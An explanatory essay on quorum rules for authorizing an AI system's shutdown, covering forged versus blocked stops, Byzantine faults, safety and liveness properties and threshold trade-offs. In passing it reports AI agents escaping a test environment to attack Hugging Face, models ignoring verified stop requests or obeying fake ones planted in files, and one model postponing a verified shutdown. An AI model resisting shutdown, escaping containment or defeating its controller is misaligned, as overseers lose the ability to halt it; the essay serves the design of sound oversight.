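# Safety and liveness limits on quorums that authorize stopping an AI system

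## What a stop quorum is and the two ways it can fail

A stop quorum is a rule that sets how many parties must agree before an AI system halts. The rule lists n keyholders, which can be people, organisations or devices, and sets a threshold k. Signatures from any k of the n keyholders are enough to order a stop, so engineers write the rule as k-of-n. Companies use rules of this kind to approve large purchases, and some electronic elections use them to protect the ballots. The theory behind them comes from distributed computing, the part of computer science that studies how machines can act together when some of them fail and the links between them are unreliable.

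Setting k, the number of signatures required for a stop, to either extreme causes problems. If one signature is enough, a stop is fast and hard to prevent, but anyone who steals one key or tricks one keyholder can halt the system. If every keyholder must sign, a thief needs all the keys to halt the system, but one missing signature prevents the stop.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research ran into the second problem in 2025. It held an online election in which three trustees each kept part of the key that decrypts the result, and decryption required all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. The association had to void the election, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and it changed its rule so that two of the three trustees suffice. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had considered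 collusion between trustees a much greater risk than locking themselves out. When the threshold is below n, no single member can block a decision. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) gives the example of a large purchase that several different subsets of employees can approve, so no one employee can hold it up.

### One stop order, from first signature to halted machines

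Suppose a company runs one model in three data centres, A, B and C. Strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it. Each centre therefore has its own controller, which checks signatures and halts the machines there. Seven keyholders can order a stop: three company officers, two outside auditors, a government regulator and one automated monitoring device. A network connects the keyholders to the controllers and to one another. The threshold, which is the number of keyholders who must sign a stop order, can be chosen freely and is four for now.

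One of the auditors sees the model copying files to an outside server and wants the model stopped. The auditor writes an order that names the model, the three centres and a serial number, and signs it. A digital signature is a string that the signer computes from the message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the message. The auditor sends the signed order to the other six keyholders, who look at the evidence and then sign, refuse or fail to answer. The order can fail at this stage if too many keyholders withhold their signatures. Someone with a stolen key could also pose as the auditor and send a false order.

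Four valid signatures on the same order make a stop certificate. The certificate can be a plain list of signatures, which shows who ordered the stop, or a threshold signature. *FedPoP* (2025) defines a threshold signature scheme as one that splits a signing key into n shares and lets any t or more holders jointly produce a single signature, which a verifier can confirm without identifying the signers. If one party collects the signatures, that party can withhold them. The scheme in *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* has no collector because every trustee broadcasts a partial signature and every recipient combines the partial signatures.

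The certificate then crosses the network to A, B and C. Congestion can delay it, and an attacker who controls a link can drop it.

A controller that receives the certificate must check that the signatures are valid, that they come from four different keyholders, and that the order is new. An attacker who recorded the certificate from last spring's drill has four genuine signatures, and could use them to halt the model at any time if the controller didn't check for reuse. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, builds checks for distinct signers and for reuse into a k-of-n scheme for the decision that follows an AI agent's halt, such as whether to resume it. Each signer counts once, and the verifier rejects records that are too old or that carry an event identifier it has already accepted. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, prevents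 reuse with a nonce, a random number that the chip generates each time and that a valid authorization must match. Fernandez also made 2,000 attempts to pass a two-signature rule with one captured key, and none succeeded. This confirms that the software counts signers correctly, but the test didn't measure how hard it would be to steal a second key.

Last of all, the controller halts the machines, or ignores the certificate and leaves them running.

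### Forged stops and blocked stops

Failures along this path are either forged stops or blocked stops. A forged stop is a halt that no honest quorum authorized. It can result from stolen keys, a replayed certificate, or a controller that halts its centre without a certificate. A blocked stop is a genuine stop order that is never completed, never reaches the controllers, or reaches them too late. Errors of judgement are neither. If four honest keyholders halt a harmless model, the stop is mistaken but not forged, and if four of the seven honestly think the model should keep running, nobody has blocked a stop.

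An attacker who forges a stop order could halt a model that a hospital depends on. A cyberattack on the University of New Mexico Health System on 26 October 2026 gives an idea of the harm when a hospital's computers go down, though it did not involve AI stop orders. ABC News reported that the attack forced the hospital to divert patients and close clinics. Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, adds that ambulances were diverted for about two hours and that outpatient surgery and appointments stopped for the rest of the day. The system has the state's only Level 1 trauma centre. The hospital caused part of the shutdown itself by sending an alert that told employees to turn off and unplug every desktop computer.

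If a stop is blocked, a misbehaving system keeps running. In July 2026 AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. By the next day they had spread from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, according to an investigation by the research institute METR described in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The runs continued because OpenAI didn't see in time that it needed to stop them, not because anyone blocked a stop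 order. Still, a stop certificate held up for the whole of 11 July would have arrived after the agents had spread from one worker to several clusters.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures in a single experiment. The researchers inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and tested how seven AI models responded. In one set of runs, the models had no way to check where a request came from. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 47.5% of genuine requests and stopped for none of the 32 fake ones that the researchers had planted in files and query results. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4.0% of genuine requests but stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes. When the researchers added a signature check for genuine requests, Qwen's failures fell to 11.7%. The trade-off between the two failures was only a tendency among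 these models, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well on both counts without any check (6.7%, and 5 of 32). Whether the trade-off becomes unavoidable when the decision depends on counting signatures is a separate question.

### Silent keyholders and lying ones

How much a stop quorum can withstand depends on how its participants fail. In a crash fault, the mildest kind, a participant stops responding but does nothing else wrong. A keyholder who has lost a key or is asleep with the phone off has crashed in this sense. In a Byzantine fault, a participant behaves arbitrarily, which can include lying, signing falsely and telling different parties different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines generals around an enemy city who have to agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them try to prevent it. *Consensus in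 the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) defines an intermediate kind, the omission fault, in which a participant follows the procedure but fails to send or receive some messages.

A bribed keyholder can do more damage than a silent one. They can sign a stop that no honest keyholder wants, which brings a forged stop one signature closer. They can refuse to sign a real one, and the others cannot tell this from a crash. They can also make some centres stop and not others. Suppose three honest keyholders have signed and sent their signatures to every centre, and the bribed one sends the fourth signature only to A. A halts while B and C keep running. Lamport and colleagues deal with this by making every loyal recipient of a signed order pass it on. In this example, it would be enough for A's controller to forward the certificate to B and C.

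Forwarding works only because the messages are signed. Suppose they were unsigned, and a keyholder sent "stop" to B's controller while A's controller reported that the same keyholder had told it to carry on. Either the keyholder or A's controller would be lying, and B's controller could not determine which. Lamport and colleagues showed that no procedure lets three parties cope with even one traitor when messages are unsigned. With signatures, A's controller would have to produce a signed "carry on", which it can do only if the keyholder signed both messages.

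Lamport and colleagues assume only that nobody can forge a *loyal* participant's signature; traitors may share keys. Even for loyal participants, they say no design can fully guarantee this, because a signature is just data and a faulty machine could produce the right data by chance. Designers can make that chance as small as they like. Theft is the more serious gap. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) notes that stolen keys satisfy any policy that counts signatures, so it proposes a second, separate check. An honest auditor whose key has been stolen therefore belongs with the Byzantine keyholders in the fault count.

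### Slow networks and cut ones

Researchers in distributed computing classify networks by what they can assume about message delay. As Dwork and colleagues define the terms, communication is synchronous if message delay has a fixed upper bound that the designers know, and asynchronous if it has no fixed upper bound. Communication is partially synchronous if a fixed bound exists but nobody knows its value, or if the value is known but the bound holds only from some unknown time on.

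The timing model determines what a controller can conclude from a missing message. Suppose the monitoring device has to send each controller an "all well" message at the start of every minute, delivery takes at most two seconds, and no two clocks differ by more than one second. If B's controller has received nothing by three seconds past the minute on its own clock, the device did not send the message on time. Lamport and colleagues also add the longest delay to the largest clock error to detect missing messages. On an asynchronous network, the silence would prove nothing, however long it lasted. If a bound exists but nobody knows it, engineers can guess a time limit, but Dwork and colleagues warn that too low a guess could soon make every participant count as faulty. Their other version of the model suits an outage or an attack on the network, where traffic to C is unreliable for a while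 and then recovers at a time no one can predict. The recovery only has to last long enough for the procedure to finish.

A partition is a network failure that leaves groups of participants unable to reach one another. Suppose a cut cable leaves C and two keyholders on one side, and A, B and the other five keyholders on the other. The five can complete a certificate and halt A and B, but they cannot get it to C. The two who can reach C are two signatures short. The model keeps running at C until someone repairs the cable or travels there. C's controller cannot distinguish the partition from a slow network or from a period when nobody wants to stop the model. Petrie discusses an extreme form of this problem, in which AI chips are shielded, offline and in unknown places, so there is no reliable way to send them an "off" signal.

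If machines halt only on a valid certificate, network partitions and delays can block a stop but cannot cause a forged one, because they cannot create signatures.

### Authorizing a stop and obeying it

A valid certificate establishes that the keyholders have authorized a stop, but the controller has to carry it out. If an attacker, or the model itself, has taken over the controller at B, the keyholders can send it all seven signatures and B's machines will keep running. Changing k makes no difference, because k sets how many signatures the order needs and the fault comes after they are counted. The formal guarantees have the same limit. Lamport and colleagues require every *loyal* lieutenant to obey a loyal commander, but guarantee nothing about disloyal lieutenants. In the example, four of the seven keyholders can order a stop, but all three controllers must comply to take the model fully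 offline.

Biyani and colleagues observed the gap directly. In each of their 63,000 main tests, a model could request a signature check and then had to stop, postpone or refuse. Models usually complied, with an overall failure rate between 0.8% and 3.6% depending on the type of task. But in sessions drawn from real developers' work, 60.8% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. One model, Kimi K3, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". These tests relied on the model to carry out its own stop order, which is the weakest arrangement. The separate controllers in the example exist to avoid it.

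One engineering remedy for disobedience is to separate the controller from the thing it controls. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites NVIDIA Sentry, a hardware design that monitors AI agents from a trust domain separate from the machine that hosts them. NVIDIA says it can quarantine an escaping agent within milliseconds. Another remedy is to increase the number of parts that carry out the order. Petrie proposes putting thousands of small circuits into each chip, each able to withhold some essential operation, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without breaking the chip. Legal authority does not guarantee obedience either. DW observed in July 2026 that a US bill letting the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down would still depend on the company's cooperation.

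The claim to test is that a stop quorum can still fail even if all three controllers obey. With seven keyholders, raising k, the number of signatures required, makes a stop harder to forge but easier to block. Slow or broken networks can also block a stop, whatever the value of k. If this is right, designers cannot eliminate the harm from failures, but they can choose where it occurs, and some places can withstand it better than others.

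## Safety and liveness as properties of a stop order

A forged stop is easier to establish than a blocked one. If the model halts at 14:07 and no honest quorum had authorized a halt by then, the stop was forged, and nothing that happens later can change that. But if a genuine order has gone out and the machines are still running an hour later, the order may be lost or merely delayed.

Computer scientists sort requirements the same way. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called a requirement a safety property if it states that something will not happen, and a liveness property if it states that something must happen. Lamport was extending a method that Robert Floyd had published ten years earlier for proving that a program gives the right answer if it finishes, and that it does finish. Few programs made of many processes are supposed to finish, so Lamport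 needed broader versions of both properties. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls taking the names from Petri nets, a notation for concurrent processes in which they have other meanings. The 1977 definitions were informal. Lamport made the definition of safety rigorous in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness in 1985.

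### The exact definitions

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂… If the system finishes, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set. In the example of seven keyholders and three data centres, a state could record which signatures exist, which messages are in transit, which machines are running, and the time.

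Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ, and σᵢβ for those states followed by the infinite run β. A property P is a safety property if every unacceptable run goes wrong beyond repair at some identifiable point:

For every infinite run σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every infinite run β.

P is a liveness property if no finite run is ever beyond repair:

For every finite run α, there is an infinite run β such that αβ is in P.

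The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one the system could never produce. The definitions therefore concern what someone could conclude from watching a finite stretch of a run without knowing how the system works.

### Halting if and only if authorized

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. They used topology, but there is also a short direct proof. Let P be any property, and let M be the smallest safety property that contains it. M consists of the runs whose finite prefixes can all be continued into P. Let L contain every run except those in M but not in P, so that the runs in both M and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite run α can be continued into L. If some continuation of α is in P, it is also in L. If none is, every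 continuation of α is outside M and therefore in L.

Take the requirement that the machines halt exactly when authorized, and for now count them as authorized once a valid stop certificate exists. Read literally, the requirement allows no gap between the certificate and the halt. One state in which the certificate exists and a machine is running would refute it, so it would be a pure safety property, and one that no controller at a distance could meet. The sensible reading is "if and only if", which splits into two parts:

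- The machines never halt before a valid certificate exists. This is a safety property, because one premature halt refutes it for good.
- If a valid certificate exists, the machines eventually halt. This is a liveness property, because however long they have been running, they could still halt.

Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, also splits the similar requirement "p until q" into a liveness part, that q eventually happens, and a safety part, that p holds continuously until q happens, if it ever does. A stop order must allow for authorization never happening, because a plain "running until authorized" would require the keyholders to stop every model eventually.

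The safety and liveness parts need different proofs. To prove safety, an engineer shows that if the rule holds, no step the controllers can take will break it. To prove liveness, the engineer needs a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of steps left between the certificate and the halt. The liveness proof fails on an unreliable network because every lost message raises that number again.

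### Why a deadline is a safety property

People who order a stop want it to happen by a deadline. Suppose the company requires a halt within T = 60 seconds of a valid certificate. If the certificate is complete at 12:00:00 and the machines at B are still running at 12:01:01, they have missed the deadline, and no later event can repair this. The requirement is therefore a safety property, even though its purpose is to make something happen.

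In *Session 9 Liveness*, a page of an online course, Lamport argues that liveness is a useful property even though proving it doesn't establish when a program will finish, which might take a billion years. Finishing in less than a billion years is a safety property, since the first billion years of the run are enough to check it. Lamport considers liveness a useful compromise because working out exact timings is often not worth the effort, and a program that never finishes will not finish within a billion years either. Proving liveness for a stop order therefore doesn't establish a deadline, but if the order might never take effect, no deadline can be guaranteed.

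Engineers often call deadlines "bounded liveness", but *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2023) handles them within the safety fragment of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, traces the confusion to the passage of time. If the clock froze at 59 seconds, the machines could run forever without breaking the 60-second rule, but if the clock is certain to advance, they can obey the rule only by halting. Henzinger therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time.

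A requirement can fall between "eventually" and "within 60 seconds" by demanding that some bound exist, even if nobody knows it yet. *From Liveness to Promptness*, by Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, observes that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean this stronger requirement. Suppose the network can lose an order any finite number of times and the sender keeps trying. Every order then gets through, but for any time limit T, there is a run with enough losses to exceed it. No single run can show that the bound is missing, because each successful stop takes a finite time. A year of drills in which the slowest stop took 40 seconds would not establish that any bound exists.

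Whether a stop meets its deadline also depends on when the clock starts. In one case, the auditor signs at 12:00, the fourth signature arrives at 12:40, and the machines halt 30 seconds later. This meets a 60-second deadline counted from the certificate, even though the auditor has waited more than 40 minutes.

### What one trusted keyholder cannot promise

On an asynchronous network, even a single keyholder cannot guarantee a halt within T seconds by sending an order. This is true even if the keyholder is honest and always awake, nobody can steal the key, and the only controller always obeys.

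Suppose the keyholder sends the order at noon and the network takes T + 1 seconds to deliver it. Until the order arrives, the controller has received the same messages as if the keyholder had sent nothing. If it halts the machines by the deadline anyway, it would also halt them when nobody had ordered a stop, which breaks the rule against unauthorized halts. If it waits for the order, it misses the deadline. A better signature scheme would not help, because no signature has arrived. The argument involves only one sender and one receiver, so it is simpler than the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson (FLP) theorem, which concerns agreement among several participants.

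The timing assumptions determine what the keyholder can promise. If delivery takes at most two seconds and the controller needs at most five to check the order and halt the machines, the keyholder can promise a halt within seven seconds. If a bound on delivery exists but nobody knows it, the keyholder can promise an eventual halt but not a deadline. If the bound holds only after the network recovers from an outage, any time limit must be counted from the recovery. If nobody ever repairs a broken cable, the keyholder cannot promise even an eventual halt. Replacing the one keyholder with a quorum removes none of these limits, and it adds the time needed to collect signatures.

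### Two meanings of "safety"

In discussions of AI, "safety" usually means protection from the model. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) describes a kill switch as "a safety device" that immediately halts a running system. Biyani and colleagues argue that the more capable agents become, the more important it is that they stop when an authorized operator tells them to. In formal terms, however, the guarantee that a genuine order eventually halts the model is a liveness property. The formal safety property is that nothing halts without authorization. It protects continued operation, so it matters most to those who depend on the model, such as a hospital. A vendor who announces a proof of safety for a stop mechanism may have proved only that outsiders cannot switch the model off.

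"Liveness" causes similar trouble. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) defines it as the guarantee that an AI system will eventually make progress toward a goal. Under that definition, a successful stop ends liveness, but for the keyholders, the stop is the good thing that liveness guarantees will eventually happen. Both uses fit Alpern and Schneider's definition, which lets whoever writes the requirement choose the "good thing".

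The formal safety property can also protect people from the agent, rather than favour its continued operation. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) want operators to get a trustworthy confirmation that an agent's authority has ended, so their safety property rules out false confirmations. In their example, an agent has queued a message and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator receives an acknowledgement of the cancellation, revokes the agent's access token and sees its process exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and act on the reservation. "Halted" therefore needs a definition before anyone can prove anything about halting. In their tests, two runs that relied on cancellation alone let such a late action through, as did one that also retired the agent's authority centrally. Two runs that added a barrier at the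 point of action blocked it. A permanent partition can prevent confirmation forever, which is a failure of liveness, but it cannot produce a false confirmation as long as the design's assumptions hold.

### Requiring permission to run

The company could replace the rule "halt when ordered" with "do no work without current permission". A system that misses a stop would then violate a safety property by computing without permission, and a finite log would be enough to prove the violation.

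A stop order with a deadline and a rule of "no work without current permission" are both safety properties, but they differ in whether a controller can enforce them. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) showed that a monitor that watches a system and terminates it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) showed that such a monitor cannot enforce all of them. Its example of an unenforceable rule is that a delivery must follow every request within three time units. If three ticks of the clock pass without a delivery, the fourth breaks the rule, and no monitor can prevent a tick. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login. A deadline that runs from the signing of a stop order resembles the delivery rule, since the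 time can run out before the order reaches the controller. "No work without current permission" resembles the login rule, provided the controller can block each step of work.

Engineers implement the new rule with leases, which are permissions that expire unless someone renews them. Suppose the machines at C have permission until 12:10. At 12:04 the keyholders decide to stop the model, but a cut cable prevents them from reaching C. They issue no renewal, so C's controller halts its machines at 12:10. A single trusted keyholder could promise the same on an asynchronous network, because the stop now depends on C's clock rather than on delivering a message. If the clock stops, the permission never expires, so Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence only when the time source is authenticated and its error has a known limit.

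Alpern and Schneider's theorem still applies to the new rule. The company also wants the model to run, and "machines with the keyholders' approval eventually get to work" is a liveness property. The cut cable that left a dangerous model running at C under the old rule now halts a harmless one, because the renewals cannot get through, and the hospital loses the use of the model.

### Hard cases

A stop that takes a year satisfies the liveness property that a genuine order eventually halts the machines, but it violates a 60-second deadline, which is a safety property, as soon as the sixtieth second has passed. Blocking a stop can therefore violate safety properties as well as liveness properties. An investigator can prove from a complete log that the machines missed a deadline, but cannot prove from a log of any length that they would never have halted.

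A mistaken stop by honest keyholders violates neither part of the requirement, because the certificate came first and the halt followed. The company could require that machines halt only if the model is dangerous. That would also be a safety property, but a controller that checks signatures cannot enforce it. Nor can the controller enforce "no halt without authorization by an honest quorum", which a halt ordered with four stolen keys violates. A finite run is enough to show the violation to anyone who knows who used the keys, but the controller lacks that information.

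Finally, suppose a clerical error sets the threshold at eight signatures when there are only seven keyholders. No valid certificate can exist, so the machines never halt, which satisfies the safety requirement that they never halt without one. Lamport gives the general case: an algorithm that never lets any process into a restricted section of code trivially keeps two processes from being there at once. The faulty threshold also satisfies "if a valid certificate exists, the machines eventually halt", and any deadline counted from the certificate, because there is never a certificate. To catch the error, the liveness requirement has to start with the signatures: if four honest keyholders sign a stop order, the machines eventually halt. The faulty threshold violates that requirement. Reading the rule proves the violation, but watching the machines can't, because they could still halt later.

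## Why every gain against forged stops costs protection against blocked ones

Lowering the faulty threshold from eight signatures to seven, the number of keyholders, makes a stop possible again, but only if all of them sign. Each further reduction of one signature lets the keyholders authorize a stop with one more of them missing, but it also lets a thief forge a stop with one fewer stolen key.

### Counting for seven keyholders

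Suppose that every honest keyholder signs in a genuine emergency, that none signs without one, and that all signatures reach the controllers. To forge a stop under a k-of-n rule, an attacker needs k signatures and therefore k corrupt keyholders, including honest people whose keys the attacker has stolen. The rule tolerates k − 1 of them. To block a stop, the attacker must leave at most k − 1 keyholders to sign, so n − k + 1 have to refuse or fall silent. The rule tolerates n − k. Adding the two tolerances gives

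(k − 1) + (n − k) = n − 1.

The threshold cancels out of the sum, so changing it just divides the same n − 1 tolerable failures differently between the two kinds. Only adding keyholders raises the total. With seven keyholders, the last two columns of the table add up to six at every threshold.

| Signatures required (k) | Corrupt keyholders needed to forge a stop | Silent or refusing keyholders needed to block one | Corrupt keyholders tolerated | Silent or refusing keyholders tolerated |
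|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from four to five would force a thief to obtain a fifth key, but it would then take only three missing keyholders to block a stop, instead of four. The cryptographers' association lowered its threshold after its failed election. Its new two-of-three rule tolerates one lost key, but only one dishonest trustee instead of two.

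Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979), one of the papers that founded threshold cryptography, uses the same arithmetic. It splits a key into n pieces so that any k of them recover it and any k − 1 reveal nothing. If n = 2k − 1, the owners can lose k − 1 pieces and still recover the key, while an opponent who has copied k − 1 of the remaining k pieces cannot. With seven pieces and a threshold of four, the scheme tolerates three lost pieces and three copied ones. Shamir also observed that a suitable threshold lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block action. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a 2018 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the number of compromised components a scheme can tolerate relative to a particular security property, and recommends considering the benefits as a possible trade-off across properties.

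To tolerate f corrupt keyholders when someone tries to forge a stop, and f missing keyholders when someone tries to block a stop, the company needs k − 1 ≥ f and n − k ≥ f. Together these give n ≥ 2f + 1, and any threshold from f + 1 to n − f will do. With seven keyholders, the company can tolerate three failures of either kind, but only if the threshold is four. If it needs to tolerate only two, the threshold can be three, four or five. Tolerating four takes at least nine keyholders.

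Adding keyholders without changing the threshold makes a stop harder to block but easier to forge. Moving from a four-of-seven rule to four-of-nine lets the quorum tolerate five missing keyholders instead of three. A thief still needs four keys, but theft becomes more likely because the thief can now pick the four worst-guarded keys out of nine instead of seven.

The tradeoff is worse for systems that must order requests as well as approve them, which need n ≥ 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faults of either kind. *Large-Scale Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Kouznetsov, Bhattacharjee and Rodrigues, 2007) gives the example of ten servers that stay consistent even if seven are faulty, but can keep working with at most one out of action. An eight-of-ten stop quorum also tolerates seven corrupt members, but it can still authorize a stop when two members are unavailable.

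The count also assumes that honest keyholders agree about what is an emergency. A four-of-seven rule tolerates three missing signatures. If one auditor doubts that the model is dangerous and refuses to sign, an attacker can block the stop by silencing three others instead of four. Likewise, if a keyholder signs by mistake, a forger needs one fewer key. A company that expects its keyholders to disagree should therefore plan on lower tolerances than the table shows.

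### From numbers to sets

Counting treats every group of three keyholders alike, although some groups are much easier to corrupt than others. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, addressed this problem for servers that hold copies of the same data. They replaced the number of faulty servers with a list of sets, called a fail-prone system, and assumed only that one of the listed sets contains all the faulty servers. If the list consists of every set of f servers, this is the usual assumption that at most f servers fail. But a list can also record that one attacker might capture all the servers in a building, or break into all those that run the same software. *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (2026) still uses Malkhi and Reiter's definitions.

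Malkhi and Reiter used a single list because a Byzantine server can both lie and withhold its answer. Two lists are worth keeping for a stop quorum, since the keyholders whose keys are easy to steal may not be the ones who are easy to silence. Let A (unrelated to data centre A) be any set of keyholders whom an attacker could make sign a false stop order together. Let R be any set whom an attacker could make refuse or fall silent together. Refusing can include signing a false message that there is no emergency.

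Suppose the company draws up these lists for its seven keyholders. The three officers keep their keys in one vault, so a thief could take all three. The auditors' firm maintains the monitoring device, so an intruder at the firm could sign as the device and as both auditors. The regulator's key forms a group on its own. These three groups are the sets A. The company could also block signatures by tampering with the device, which is in its building, and ordering its officers not to sign. A power cut could silence the auditors and the regulator, whose offices are in the same city. These two groups are the sets R.

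No threshold works against these threats. The largest A has three members, so the threshold must be at least four. The largest R has four members and leaves three to sign, so the threshold can be at most three. However, the quorum can resist every attack on both lists if it halts the system only when the signers come from at least two of the three groups whose members could sign falsely together. No single theft produces signatures from two groups. If the officers and the device refuse, the auditors and the regulator can still sign, and they come from two groups. If the power cut silences the auditors and the regulator, the officers and the device can still sign, and they also come from two groups.

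A resistant rule exists because no A and R together contain every keyholder. With U for the full set of keyholders, the condition is

A ∪ R ≠ U for every A and every R on the lists.

The table shows who remains outside each pair.

| Could sign falsely together | Outside both sets if the officers and device refuse | Outside both sets if a power cut silences the auditors and regulator |
|---|---|---|
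| Three officers | Two auditors, regulator | Device |
| Two auditors, device | Regulator | Three officers |
| Regulator | Two auditors | Three officers, device |

Tas, Han and colleagues (2023) proved in *Interchain Timestamping for Mesh Security* that a condition of this kind is necessary for any group of machines that maintains a common ledger on a synchronous network. If the honesty of some set of machines is enough for the ledger to keep accepting entries, that set must not be contained in any set whose corruption the ledger has to survive. For a stop quorum, the honesty of the keyholders outside R has to be enough, so they must not all belong to any one A. If they did, A and R together would contain every keyholder.

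*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies the condition to one-shot approvals, where several parties give verdicts on a single action and a gateway either carries it out or does not. A stop order has this form, with the controller as the gateway. Zanolini credits the proof of necessity to Tas and colleagues and presents the application to single decisions as new.

### Two situations a controller cannot tell apart

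Suppose the company can also persuade the regulator to hold off, perhaps by promising that the company will repair the model. The officers, the device and the regulator now form one set R. The auditors and the device still form one set A, and the two sets together contain all seven keyholders.

At noon the controller at B receives a stop order with valid signatures from both auditors. The other five keyholders send signed messages that there is no emergency. These messages could have come about in two ways:

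- **Forgery.** The model is harmless. An intruder at the auditors' firm has signed with the auditors' keys, and the other five keyholders are telling the truth.
- **Emergency.** The model is dangerous. The auditors are telling the truth, and the company has made the other five deny it.

The controller must keep the machines running in the forgery and halt them in the emergency, but it receives the same seven messages at the same times in both cases, so any rule it follows will produce the same action. If it halts the machines, an attacker can forge a stop, and if it keeps them running, an attacker can block a real one.

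The general proof has the same structure. Suppose some A and R together contain every keyholder, and let S be the keyholders outside R. All of S lies inside A, so an attacker who can corrupt A can make everyone in S sign falsely. If there is no emergency, S can sign falsely while R honestly reports that there is none. If there is an emergency, S can sign honestly while R falsely reports that there is none. The controller receives the same messages in both cases, so no rule can be correct in both.

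Tas and colleagues need three scenarios instead of two because a ledger fails when two readers end up with conflicting versions of it. In their third scenario, the corrupt machines present one history to one reader and a different history to another. A controller makes a single yes-or-no decision, so two scenarios are enough.

Randomizing the decision does not help either. If the controller halts with probability p when it receives these messages, the forged stop succeeds with probability p and the emergency stop is blocked with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to one.

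The proof assumes that the controller learns about the danger only from the keyholders. Engineers could give the controller its own sensor, but an attacker might deceive or disable that too, so the company would have to add it to the lists as an eighth keyholder. In Zanolini's framework, however, if a correct verdict comes with evidence that anyone can check, the gateway can accept one valid piece from anyone. Suppose the rule were "halt if the model has signed a message to a forbidden address", and the model's signing key were secure. One honest keyholder with the signed message could then stop the model, and six corrupt ones could not fake such a message. But a judgement that a model is dangerous seldom comes with evidence of this kind, so controllers usually have to rely on the keyholders' word.

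### When the sets leave someone out

If no A and R together contain all the keyholders, the company can always find a rule that works. One such rule is that the controller halts unless all the signers belong to a single set A. No attack on the list can then forge a stop, because the false signers always belong to one such set. No attack on the list can block a stop either. If R refuses to sign in an emergency, everyone outside R still signs. Those signers can't all belong to one A, because that A and R would then together contain all the keyholders.

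This is the most permissive rule that prevents forged stops. The strictest rule that prevents blocked stops halts the machines only when the signers include everyone outside some R. In the example with two sets R, it requires signatures from either both auditors and the regulator, or all three officers and the device. An order signed by one officer and the regulator would halt the machines under the permissive rule but not under the strict one. Zanolini proved that the rules that prevent both failures are exactly those between these two, provided that an extra signature never cancels a halt.

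At one extreme, the permissive rule uses only the sets A, so it resists forgery even if the company has overlooked a way to silence its keyholders. At the other, the strict rule uses only the sets R, so a genuine stop gets through even if the company has misjudged which keys a thief could take together. Zanolini therefore recommends building the rule from whichever list one knows better.

Plain counting is a special case. Suppose an attacker can make b keyholders do anything, a further a keyholders only sign falsely, and r others only refuse or fall silent. The largest forging set then has a + b members and the largest refusing set has r + b, so the condition becomes

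n > a + r + 2b.

A bribed keyholder counts twice because they can either sign a false stop order or refuse to sign a real one, while a sleeping keyholder can only fail to sign. With two keyholders bribed and two asleep, the right-hand side is six, so at least seven keyholders are needed. With seven, the threshold has to be three signatures. A threshold of two would let the bribed keyholders forge a stop by themselves, and a threshold of four would let them block a real one by refusing to sign while the other two slept, since only three keyholders would be left to sign.

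### Weights, hierarchies and vetoes

Giving some keyholders more votes than others can protect against both forged and blocked stops where no equal vote does, as in the example with two sets R. Suppose the regulator has three votes, everyone else has one, and a stop takes four of the nine votes. The officers have three votes between them, the auditors and the device have three, and the regulator has three, so no single theft yields enough votes to forge a stop. The remaining keyholders can still authorize a stop, with five votes if the officers and the device refuse, and four if the power cut silences the auditors and the regulator.

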